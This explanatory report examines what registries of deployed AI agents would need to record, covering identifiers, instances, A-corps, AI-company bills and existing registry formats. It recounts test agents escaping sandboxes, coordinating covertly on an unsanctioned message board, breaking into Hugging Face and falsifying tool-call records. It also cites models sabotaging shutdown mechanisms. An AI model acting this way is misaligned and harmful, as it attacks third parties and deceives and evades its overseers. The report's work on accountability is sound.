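# What a registry of deployed AI agents would need to record

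## What is a registry of AI agents for?

A registry of AI agents is a database that links software acting online to facts about it, most importantly the person or company responsible for it. Vehicle registers do this for cars, and company registers do it for firms. Interest has grown as AI systems have moved from answering questions to placing orders, sending email and running code. After a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) judged that many relevant standards are being developed but the means to identify and track today's agents are still lacking.

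### The agent and the parties around it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Agents differ from chatbots, which interact only with their users, and from ordinary software such as a sorting routine, which cannot work from a loose instruction.

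Maria asks a shopping agent for running shoes in size 39 for under €100, and the agent compares shops, picks a pair and pays. The agent runs on a *model*, a trained network stored as a very large set of numbers (its weights). The *developer* is the company that trained the model. The *deployer* is the company that runs the agent and offers it to Maria. The deployer may be the developer, or a start-up that rents the model and builds a shopping service on top. Maria is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent buys. The shoe shop deals with an *instance*, one running copy with Maria's instructions, its own history of interaction and its own set of tools. Thousands of other instances may be running on the same model at that moment for other customers.

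Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, build their proposal on the instance because two instances of the same system can behave quite differently. Users give them different instructions, an attacker may hijack one of them, or one may simply malfunction. If hidden text on a web page causes Maria's agent to order forty pairs, her neighbour's agent may still be working properly. (Where one agent stops and another begins is harder to settle than this example suggests, and the next section takes it up.)

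An *identifier* is a unique string that refers to one registered thing. The 2024 paper suggests a string in two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to each instance. An *attribute* is any fact attached to the identifier, such as the deployer's name or a list of past incidents. A *credential* is a signed statement that the recipient can check, such as a bank's statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a customer whose identity the bank has verified. The *registry* holds identifiers with their attributes and answers queries about them.

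Identifiers, credentials and registers do different jobs. Anyone can copy an identifier, so a shop that receives one knows little until a credential, or some other technical link, shows that the identifier belongs to the agent now acting. Without a register, there is also nowhere to look the identifier up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that proposed agent identifiers establish that an agent was involved, while registration under the paper's own scheme also ties the agent to a known legal person.

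### Four reasons to look an agent up

When an agent causes harm, investigators have to determine which system acted and under whose authority, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes. They therefore need the identity of the instance, its deployer, a route to the principal and, where one agent started another, the link between the two. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues describes a case in which a user starts an agent to run scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents, possibly with several different deployers, to place the calls. If the telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call record, police can trace the call to the deployer, then to the original agent, and finally to the user. The user's name need not be public, since the deployer can hold it until it receives a warrant. The paper notes that police could also trace IP addresses through internet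 providers, so in this case identifiers might only save time.

Entries also have to distinguish individual instances of an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers for instances, not just for models or types, because otherwise investigators cannot tell from a log which of several identical sub-agents did the damage. A registry entry does not replace the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the records that investigators need, including the inputs and outputs of each component of the agent. The developer or deployer keeps these records, but the registry can lead investigators to whoever holds them.

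A shop deciding whether to sell to Maria's agent needs different facts within seconds. It has to know that some legal person is responsible for the order and that the agent is allowed to spend this much. It may also care whether anyone has checked the agent for prompt injection, meaning planted text that an agent treats as instructions. It does not need Maria's name. In the scheme of *How to Count AIs* (2026), the agent would present a credential from a registered corporate entity. Investigators could later learn which human controls that entity, but the seller ordinarily would not. Hadfield and colleagues would let the counterparty ignore identity, confirm only that a registered identifier exists, or query particular items in the agent's profile, depending on how risky the deal is. Even a check of trustworthiness alone needs an identifier, because a safety certificate is useless if the shop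 cannot tell that it belongs to the agent placing the order.

When an agent urgently needs to be switched off, the useful facts are a working contact for someone who can do it and an identifier precise enough for the deployer to find the right run. For example, an agent that gathers recommendations from many websites might begin to spam discussion forums and flood services with malformed requests while its user pays no attention. Each service can block the agent, but it can carry on elsewhere. If it has shown the same identifier everywhere, the deployer can tell that the reports concern one instance and shut it down. The person who can do this is often not the person who would be liable in court, so a registered legal name and address that would be useful in a lawsuit may not help anyone stop the agent quickly. The deployer may also fail to respond, as the 2024 paper acknowledges.

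The remaining use is to connect incidents. A regulator may want to know whether ten complaints concern one misbehaving agent, ten agents of one user, or ten agents that share a faulty model, because each case needs a different remedy. To distinguish them, the registry must record an identifier that stays the same across services and over time, the exact version of the model, and links to the instances that came before and after. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the history of that aircraft and can also lead to records about its type. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents when one effectively continues another.

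These uses conflict. An identifier that stays constant for years is the best way to connect incidents, but it would also let every shop that Maria's agent visits share information about her, much as cookies let advertisers follow people between websites. Sellers mostly need current, impersonal facts, while investigators want names and history. If a registry gave every enquirer the same answer, it would either withhold what investigators need or tell sellers too much about users like Maria.

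### Why existing identifiers do not suffice

The existing arrangements may be enough for Maria's shoe purchase, since the shop has her account and card. They fail when an agent works across many services, or starts or deals directly with other agents.

An IP address is a number that identifies a network connection. It leads to an internet provider or a cloud company and from there, with effort and perhaps a warrant, to a subscriber. Many agents can share an address, and an agent can send its traffic through somebody else's machine.

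User accounts separate users' activity, so two agents working from Maria's account look alike. Some accounts identify their holder only by a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues (2025) also point out that no comparable login exists for dealings between agents, or for other parties that might take responsibility for an agent, such as an insurer.

An API key is a string that a program presents to use an online service. Each key usually belongs to one user or device at one service. A forum that revokes a key blocks the agent only from that forum, and two services cannot tell from their separate keys that they are dealing with the same agent. A program can include its name with each request, but any attacker can send the same name.

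A system card, in which a developer describes a system and its test results, has the opposite weakness. It applies equally to every instance of the system, including one that an attacker has hijacked. Hadfield and colleagues note that such documents are based mainly on tests done before release. They can also become outdated. *IDs for AI Systems* reports that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original card. A system card doesn't identify anyone by itself, but a registry entry could usefully link to it.

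### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. They ran in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments without direct internet access, but could fetch software packages through a shared internal server. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used this server as an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

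According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

After a break-in, Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not whose it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes. The company did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It had no suspect when it reported the attack to the police. According to a later Hugging Face timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's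 *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had used a hijacked machine at a third company as their base. Looking up that machine's address would have led to a cloud provider's customer that was itself a victim.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and its investigators had also found the outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from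 an OpenAI conference talk and concludes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this exchange. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July.

The trace therefore came a week after the intrusion ended and relied on matching credentials, a hostname and an account that had been left behind. It worked because OpenAI was searching its own systems, had preserved the files and came forward. This case was easier than the ones Hadfield and colleagues warn about, where a malicious operator would cover its tracks or an agent with no principal might run on poorly monitored machines.

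Suppose each agent had a registry entry listing OpenAI as deployer, the model, the evaluation run and an emergency contact. If Hugging Face had been able to find that entry when it first noticed the intruder, it could have asked OpenAI to halt the test days before OpenAI made the connection. An earlier halt would have mattered because the test agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. But nothing the agents presented to Hugging Face would have led to an entry. They came in using other people's credentials and machines, and software that does this will not present its own identifier. The entry would have helped only if something outside the agents' control had attached the identifier to their traffic, or if Hugging Face had refused uploads from software without one. How to attach identifiers, by signatures or other means, is a separate problem.

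The benefit of a registry inside OpenAI is easier to see. Many research workloads used one shared credential for the package server, so the credential alone did not show which agent had acted. The agents also chose their own names, and METR's team at first mistook the "PHASEONE" in one name, PHASEONE10841, for a stage in a joint project. To work out who had written what, the team traced messages back through about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the transcripts were missing some activity, and over 7% contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. Externally assigned identifiers, in logs that the agents could not alter, would have saved the investigators much of this work. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluation runs by workload, agent type or task, which is a kind of private registry.

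Yet these agents might well not have been listed even if a public registry had existed. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues defines a deployer as an organisation that runs AI systems *for users*, and this test had no outside user. OpenAI was developer, deployer and principal at once. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available in a version with full safeguards, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. Even a complete register of released models would therefore not have included the model behind nearly all of the attack.

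OpenAI also had little reason to identify the agents to anyone, because it believed that they could not reach anyone. A duty to register that begins with release, or with the first customer, leaves such agents out. A duty that begins when an agent has tools and any path to a network would cover them, and an internal inventory of all agents might too. Sabin (2026) reported in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the Stop Rogue AI Act would call on organisations to keep such an inventory. Covering these agents would mean recording a very large number of them. The ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July alone launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board.

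## What counts as one agent?

A population register can give each person one code for life, as Estonia's does, because people do not split in two. But an operator can *fork* a software agent into versions that then develop separately, *clone* it into identical copies, or *merge* two agents into one that draws on the history of both. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity scheme to track agents through all these changes, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Whoever builds such a scheme has to decide what gets its own record.

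| Unit | What stays constant | What triggers a new record | How many records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights | Retraining or fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) | A few per developer, and many more once outsiders alter open weights |
| Deployed system: a model plus the software and standing instructions around it | The combination of deployer, software and model version | A new model version or a major change to the software | One or more per product |
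| Instance | One user and one history of interaction | A new session, a copy or a branch | One per running copy, possibly billions |
| Mandate: a principal's permission for a job | The principal, the task and its limits | A new job, new limits or renewal | One per job |
| Company that agents run | A legal person with owners and assets | The formation of another company | One per company, whatever software it uses |

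A registry with coarse units, such as models, hides differences between agents. In the Hugging Face breach, a registry of models would have had one entry for the main research model, covering both agents that joined the attack and those that did not.

If each instance counted as one agent, a single task could add many records to the registry. *How to Count AIs* notes that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from early 2026, could already direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Most of these sub-agents would have stopped running before anyone looked up their records.

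It is not always clear when a change to a deployed system makes it a new agent. Chan and colleagues would give ChatGPT a new system identifier when the model behind it changes from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But a new tool or a rewritten instruction can also change what an agent does, and a deployer may make such changes every week. A registry would need a threshold below which a change only updates the existing record.

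A mandate remains valid through all of these changes. If Maria lets an agent spend up to €100 on running shoes by Friday, that mandate applies whether one copy of the agent does the job or thirty do. The mandate records what she authorised but not which software acted, and a hijacked helper works under the same mandate as one that hasn't been hijacked.

### Instances, branches and merges

For most purposes, Chan and colleagues define an instance by an initial user and a context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. This definition ignores memory that carries over between sessions, so an appendix gives a more general one. An instance begins when someone loads a system for a user, and it consists of that user and the whole history of interaction since. The user can be a person, a group or another program, so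 an agent that starts a helper can be the helper's user.

The line falls between instances because an instance's earlier actions can affect what it does next, while another instance's actions can affect it only if the two exchange messages or change something they share, such as a bank account. A shop that deals with one instance therefore needs to know about that instance's past malfunctions more than another's, although another instance's failure may still hint at a flaw in the model they share. The separation is slightly imperfect in practice, because two instances on one chip can disturb each other's calculations.

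Most of the paper's rules for assigning identifiers follow from this definition. A new session gets a new identifier. If a user asks for a second answer to the same question and then continues from both answers, this creates two *branches*. Each gets its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. The same goes for a copy that someone makes for a different user, since the original's incidents may help that user decide whether to trust the copy.

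A *composite* combines existing instances. In the appendix's example, a program takes input from two users, has their instances debate each other, and returns one result to both. The composite gets a new identifier with links to its parts, because the original instances can keep running alongside it.

Fine-tuning changes the system, so the fine-tuned version gets a new system identifier that links back to the old one. Chan and colleagues are wary of adding details of the fine-tuning data, because users may expect that data to stay private.

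The paper tentatively suggests that a *reloaded* instance, which a user resumes from a saved state, keep its old identifier, because earlier incidents and context are still relevant to how the instance will behave. A new identifier linked to the old one would preserve the same information.

The reload rule can conflict with the branch rule, because a user may be able to load the same saved state twice. Two running copies would then share an identifier, and someone reading a log could not tell them apart. A registry could avoid this by keeping the old identifier only when no other copy of the saved state is running.

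If the links between records are complete, it matters less where one instance ends, because an investigator can reach the same history whether a copy's record includes its ancestor's past or points to it. But deployers can miss links because they see only what passes through their own software. A user can bypass the reload function by pasting an old conversation into a new session. She can also write a program on her own computer that combines instances from two deployers, and neither deployer would detect the combination. Deployers could search a user's sessions for similar inputs, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high. If someone merges or alters the models themselves where their developers cannot see it, finding the ancestor requires technical tests on the models.

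### Thin and thick identity

An instance record shows what happened to one copy. *How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from what a court would want to do about what happened. In its opening story, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of cheap open-source agents that probe nearby routers. The FBI arrives three months later because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy that approved one of the routes.

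*Thin identity* ties each action to a human principal. Nobody has to decide whether the seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen, as long as each can be traced to the right person. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can reward or punish the AI itself.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want thick identity because a principal may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what an agent will do. They draw an analogy to a Walmart employee who murders several people. Walmart may deserve some blame, but a legal system that could hold only Walmart liable would do little to deter the employee, who is best placed to prevent the killings.

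Deterrence works only if the penalty reaches the right target. The paper gives the example of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna changes nothing. If instead both are content as long as either succeeds, punishing one of them also fails, and the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. The number of agents therefore depends on their goals, which nobody can reliably read from a model's weights. Behaviour is also uncertain evidence of goals, because two instances can act alike for different reasons.

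Copies make this harder. An agent whose goal is for its user to get help can cooperate with its copies, while an agent whose goal is to be *the one who helps* has to compete with them. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. The paper takes this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But the same prompt also included the claim that they would never run again, which could have caused the increase by itself.

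### The A-corp and its registry

The paper's solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law would not recognise the AI systems inside it as separate actors. Any action that carried the A-corp's digital signature would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not argue in its defence that a sub-agent had exceeded its powers.

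A secret *private key* produces the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching *public key*. The human owner would give the private key to a managing AI, which could issue tokens with narrower powers. In the paper's example, "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" lets one helper inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the limit without needing to know whether two helpers are the same agent.

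A national registry would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys. A change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it. The registry could also show what each key may do, such as commit the A-corp to at most $10,000, deal in one class of assets or act until a given date. Any action beyond those limits would fail the check. The signatures would make it possible to trace an action to a token and then to the owner. But if the manager gives one token to five copies, the signatures cannot show which of the five acted.

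The paper predicts that too few people would register their agents voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer prefers anonymous counterparties. The law would therefore require agents to register before taking economically significant actions and require businesses to check their registration, perhaps only in high-risk sectors.

### Would an A-corp behave as one agent?

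Registration alone would give an A-corp thin identity. The paper relies on incentives to produce thick identity. An AI needs resources, especially computing power, to pursue almost any goal, and it would hold them through an A-corp. If the managing AI gave full powers to an AI with different goals, that AI could spend the assets on its own project or do something illegal that would lead a court to seize them. The manager therefore has reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals, much as company founders give co-founders more authority than they give stock clerks. For example, a manager that wants to book a flight to Istanbul might limit a copy that prefers Copenhagen to researching cars to the airport.

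Managers will sometimes misjudge. On the paper's account, a badly organised A-corp would waste its assets, lose access to computing power and close. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be those whose AI systems work towards a common set of goals.

The argument holds only if AIs have almost no way to get resources except through A-corps. According to the paper, sellers of computing power will prefer registered buyers, but an agent that hijacks a machine, as those in the Hugging Face breach did, gets computing power without buying it.

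It also needs the AI to have something to lose. Human owners can withdraw an A-corp's money, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib concede in a footnote that owners have no natural reason to let an AI spend it on the AI's own goals. Owners might allow some spending as a kind of salary. An agent that can reach its goal with one harmful act would still have little reason to fear a later fine. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib list catastrophic one-off harms among the objections they will address, but none of their replies deals with such harms directly.

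The biggest gap in the argument is that it has no way to group companies that share a model and a goal. A thousand such A-corps would be one agent by the logic of the twins, yet the registry would show a thousand, and a fine against one would barely deter the rest. Limited liability, which the paper favours, even encourages this splitting, since an owner can keep the assets in one company and the risks in another. According to the paper, registration and capital requirements would make large numbers of A-corps costly, but whether that prevents splitting depends largely on how high those costs are. Courts could also hold owners personally liable for companies with too little capital.

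Selection removes companies that run out of money, but human firms can survive for decades with feuding managers, and a company may profit from harm that nobody traces to it. To support the incentive argument, the paper describes an online simulation in which language models change their choices when legal penalties change. This supports the premise that models respond to incentives, but it falls far short of showing that whole companies of models would become coherent. An A-corp's entry would be good evidence of who owns it but weak evidence that its software has one set of goals.

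One of the three other objections the paper addresses is that it treats software as if software had desires. The paper's answer is that it assumes only goal-directed behaviour that adjusts to costs, which is enough for the incentive argument.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. The paper answers that A-corps would keep the AI's wealth where courts can see and seize it, offer it a lawful way to prosper, and give other A-corps a reason to defend the legal order. But courts can seize that wealth only while the AI is too weak to resist, so this reply covers the period critics worry about least.

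The last objection is that A-corps could control much of the economy. The paper points out that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Redistribution relies on voters keeping their political power after losing much of their economic power.

Hadfield and colleagues doubt that legal personhood is necessary. Existing liability, property and company law might already hold people responsible for their agents, and creating a new legal person could help them avoid that responsibility.

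### AI-run companies in Argentina and Delaware

In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a company-law bill with a new category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that such a company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

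That would give a register a named person who is more exposed than the owner of an A-corp. Experts consulted by the news agency EFE still called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity", in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Unlimited liability reduces the scope for impunity, but a victim can recover no more than the promoter owns. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, covers automated companies and the identification of their real owners.

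The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial with exemptions from some rules. A firm would apply separately for each service it wanted to test, and each test could last up to 24 months.

The founding certificate would list the company's name, its single owner, its registered office, its registered agent (the firm that accepts legal papers for it), its purpose and the fact that an AI agent manages it. The draft forbids any other information, so the certificate would omit the model, its developer and any public key. A summary of the agent's "structure, abilities, and training" would go into a separate operating agreement. The owner could replace the managing agent without changing the certificate, so the company, like an A-corp,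 would persist while its software changed. Without a public key, though, nobody could use the certificate to check that a particular piece of software acts for the company. An AIC would have to give its registration number to anyone it dealt with, but an impostor could give the same number.

The certificate might not name a human either. Only entities organised under Delaware law could apply to the sandbox, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals, so the named owner would be another company or similar body. If that owner is a limited liability company, its own founding certificate doesn't have to say who owns it. The AIC's registered agent would hold contact details for an individual representative, so there would still be a way to reach a person.

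The owner would have to keep enough capital in the AIC. Ownership alone would then not make it liable for what the AIC did, unless the owner used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or knowingly or carelessly let it act outside its stated purpose. The draft's main author told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that this liability shield is the incentive to take part. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of the company Norm Ai, emphasised accountability instead, arguing in a Fortune commentary (2026) that a legal form creates a clear target for responsibility and damages. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay founded the firm building it. Delaware's legislature is not due to consider the bill until 2027.

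### One customer and twenty helpers

Maria asks her agent, which runs on model X at deployer A, to plan a week in Lisbon. The agent starts twenty helpers, twelve on model X at deployer A and eight on model Y at deployer B. The next morning, deployer B reloads one of its eight helpers to check a hotel price.

| Unit | First day | After the reload | Question the count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 2 | Which other agents may share a fault? |
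| Deployed system | 2 | 2 | Who can stop the helper, and whose software surrounded the model? |
| Instance | 21 | 21, or 22 if the reload gets a new identifier | Which copy acted, and what had it done before? |
| Mandate | 1 | 1 | Who authorised the job, and within what limits? |
| Company | 1 if Maria owns an A-corp for her agent, otherwise 0 | No change | Which company can the hotel sue, and what does it own? |

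Suppose the reloaded helper books a room it had already booked the day before. If it kept its identifier, deployer B can see at once that one helper booked twice. If it was given a new identifier with no link to the old one, the records show two helpers that each made one booking, and the fault is much harder to find.

If deployer B had also moved to a new version of model Y overnight, there would be three models and three systems. The helper would get a new system identifier but keep its old instance identifier. An investigator would have reason to ask whether the update caused the mistake and whether other customers' helpers had made it too.

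The mandate count stays at one because the helpers' permissions all derive from the one Maria gave her agent. A register that recorded each permission separately would also reach 21, with one from Maria to her agent and twenty from the agent to its helpers.

Deployer B can't reconstruct the whole group by itself. It sees eight helpers that an outside program started, and it can link them to Maria's agent only if the agent passes on its identifier. The model and system records, and the record of any company Maria owned, would exist before she asked for anything. The instance and mandate records are new for each job, and at first only Maria, her agent and the two deployers can create them.

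## What do existing agent registries record?

Most registries in this field are catalogues that developers search for a tool or an agent to do some job, so the records give an address to call and a description of the service. In the Lisbon example, the hotel's booking service has good reason to be listed, but Maria's agent doesn't, because it only makes calls and no developer needs to find it. An investigator, however, starts with a duplicate booking and wants to know whose agent made it.

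### Catalogues of tools and agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. Its official registry lists MCP servers, which are programs that offer agents tools such as a database search. The registry has no entries for the agents that use them. An example entry in the MCP documentation, for an invented service named ACME Analytics, has a unique name, a title, a one-line description, a version number, a web address and a note that callers must send a secret key. According to the software company Glama (2026), the registry adds the dates of publication and last update, and a status of active, deprecated or deleted.

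The specimen has no field for the person or company behind the server. The server's name offers a clue, since the publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that the name begins with. But according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry does not check who controls the address in the entry, so somebody could open a GitHub account and publish an entry that sends callers to another company's server. For software that users install from npm, a large public store of code packages, the Model Context Protocol rules also require the package itself to contain the matching server name.

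The software company Stacklok publishes an entry in this format whose name begins with the GitHub account "stacklok". The code is in an account named "StacklokLabs", and the server runs on a web domain with Stacklok's name. All three probably belong to one company, but a reader has to infer this because the registry's name check would cover only the first.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in 2025, describes each agent in an *Agent Card*. Whoever runs the agent publishes this small file at a standard place on the agent's domain, and other agents read it before they send work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to give the agent's name, description, version, addresses, capabilities, accepted formats and skills. The field for the organisation that provides the agent is optional, so a valid card can leave out who runs the agent. A digital signature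 is also optional. Google Cloud has a registry that accepts these cards, and Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* make the field for the agent's owner optional too.

A2A also requires an agent to create a unique identifier for every new task, and allows another identifier that groups the tasks of one conversation. These would help to separate Maria's booking from another customer's. But they are in the messages between the two agents, not in the card, so an outsider who reads the card learns nothing about individual jobs.

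AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service, which engineers at Cisco helped to design, identifies each record by a *hash*, a string computed from the record's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The publisher signs the record, which can list the models, tools and data sources that the agent needs (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*). MCP and A2A records, however, have no standard field for the model. AGNTCY also pairs each agent's identifier with the cryptographic material that others need to check it (AGNTCY, *Identifiers*).

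When a record's identifier is a hash of its contents, any edit changes the identifier and can be detected. But correcting a spelling mistake changes it just as recording a new model does, so following an agent over time requires a second, stable identifier. The hash also covers only the record, so an operator can swap the model behind a running agent without changing the hash, as long as the description stays the same.

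The Agent Name Service is a proposed directory of agents, modelled on the domain-name system. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) credits it with better naming but finds that the field still lacks evidence of what agents can do and whether they remain in service. Singh and colleagues suggest that AGNTCY could use ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for agents, to store hashes of its signatures on a blockchain. That would make a record's history harder to rewrite, but it would not establish the signer's legal identity.

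The NANDA index, which researchers at MIT are developing with partners, splits each agent's record in two. The index itself holds a signed entry of at most 120 bytes, with the agent's identifier and the addresses of further information. The signature takes 64 of those bytes, so nearly everything of interest has to be in a linked document, the *AgentFacts*, which presents the agent's capabilities, endpoints and any audit results as signed claims. These claims often expire within five minutes, and their issuers can withdraw them sooner. The short lifespan suits a shop that wants current facts, but an investigator three months later can use the expired claims only if somebody kept them. Singh and colleagues judge both NANDA and AGNTCY favourably, but several of them are building these systems, and their paper compares designs without measuring any registry in use.

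### A specimen entry from Microsoft

An organisation can give each agent an account in Entra, Microsoft's system for controlling who may log in to what. Microsoft says a separate registry, now part of its Agent 365 product, lists all the organisation's agents, including those without an Entra account.

Microsoft's documentation includes an example entry for the "Contoso Travel Booking Agent", which belongs to a fictional company. The entry begins with a unique identifier, a display name and a description of the agent's job, which is booking flights and hotels. The display name is required, but nobody checks it against what the agent does.

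The entry also lists two owners by their directory codes. Separate fields identify the agent's creator, who is the first owner, and the person who last published it, who is the second. Another field holds the code of an application that manages the agent. Microsoft requires either an owner or a managing application, so another entry could list an application instead of a human owner and still be complete.

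The entry also records that the agent came from "ContosoAgentStore", where its identifier was "contoso-sales-v1", and that it was created on 15 February 2025 and last changed on 10 March. The old identifier suggests a sales agent, although the display name and description are about travel. The mismatch means nothing here because the example is invented, but in a real entry it would be worth checking whether someone had repurposed a sales agent. The date of the last change would help only a little, because the entry does not record what changed.

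The remaining fields link to other records. One points to the agent's Entra account, and another can point to a *blueprint*, the template for all agents of one type. The entry can also hold an agent card with a version, provider and list of skills, but the entry has no field for the model.

Suppose this agent books the same Lisbon room twice. If the hotel can pass on an identifier, Contoso's administrators can find the entry, ask the two owners about the booking and disable the account. The hotel cannot look up the agent itself, because the registry is internal and the owners' codes mean nothing outside Contoso.

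The Entra account adds a *sponsor*, a person or group who is responsible for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent account but makes owners, who look after the technical side, optional. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that employee becomes the sponsor. Sponsors can disable the agent themselves, so the record identifies someone who can act quickly, while the organisation remains the obvious party to sue.

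A compulsory sponsor field can still become useless. When a sponsor leaves, responsibility passes automatically to their manager, and Microsoft warns that nobody receives an alert unless the organisation has set one up. The field then names a current employee who may never have heard of the agent.

According to Microsoft, the account record also shows the agent's permissions and whether the account is enabled. Separate systems hold alerts about risky behaviour and sign-in logs. Microsoft bars agents from holding permission to create more agent accounts. This limits uncontrolled copying, but it probably means twenty helpers would share the account of the agent that started them.

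The table sets the five formats side by side. Its entries for AGNTCY and NANDA follow the 2025 descriptions by Singh and colleagues.

| | MCP registry | A2A Agent Card | AGNTCY directory | Microsoft Entra and Agent 365 | NANDA index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit registered | Tool server | Agent service at an address | Description of an agent or tool server | Agent inside one organisation | Agent, or a pointer to an outside listing |
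| Identifier | Name that begins with an account or domain | Web address of the host | Hash of the record | Code from the organisation's directory | Agent identifier in a signed index entry |
| Named owner | None beyond the name | Optional provider | Signer of the record | Sponsor for an account; owner or managing application for a registry entry | No set field; a signed claim could name one |
| Check on the owner | Control of the account or domain | Control of the domain | Signer's digital identity | Sponsor must be in the same directory | Depends on who signs the claim |
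| Model and version | Server version only | Agent version only | Required models; new hash for each version | Optional version; no model field | No set field for the model |
| Permissions | Credentials that callers need | Credentials that callers need | Conditions such as required tools and budgets | Access that the agent itself holds | Signed claims about capabilities |
| Parent agent | None | None | None | None; a blueprint links agents of one type | None |
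| Expiry or revocation | Active, deprecated or deleted | None | No set field | Account enabled or disabled | Short-lived claims that issuers can withdraw |
| Incident history | None | None | None | Risk alerts and logs, in separate systems | None; signed audit results possible |

In the permissions row, the MCP and A2A records describe what a caller must present to use a service, while Microsoft's record describes what the agent itself may do. Microsoft's is closer to what a hotel would want to know before accepting a booking.

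Catalogues can manage without a verified owner because their users quickly notice most other errors. If an address is dead, the first call fails and the developer tries another service. But a false owner's name causes no trouble until the agent harms someone, and by then the publisher may have disappeared. A register meant for accountability therefore has to check the responsible party before an entry goes live. Proof that somebody controls a domain or a GitHub account helps, but it does not establish who could pay damages. A stricter check would burden someone who gives away a small tool, with little benefit.

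### Dead entries and silent changes

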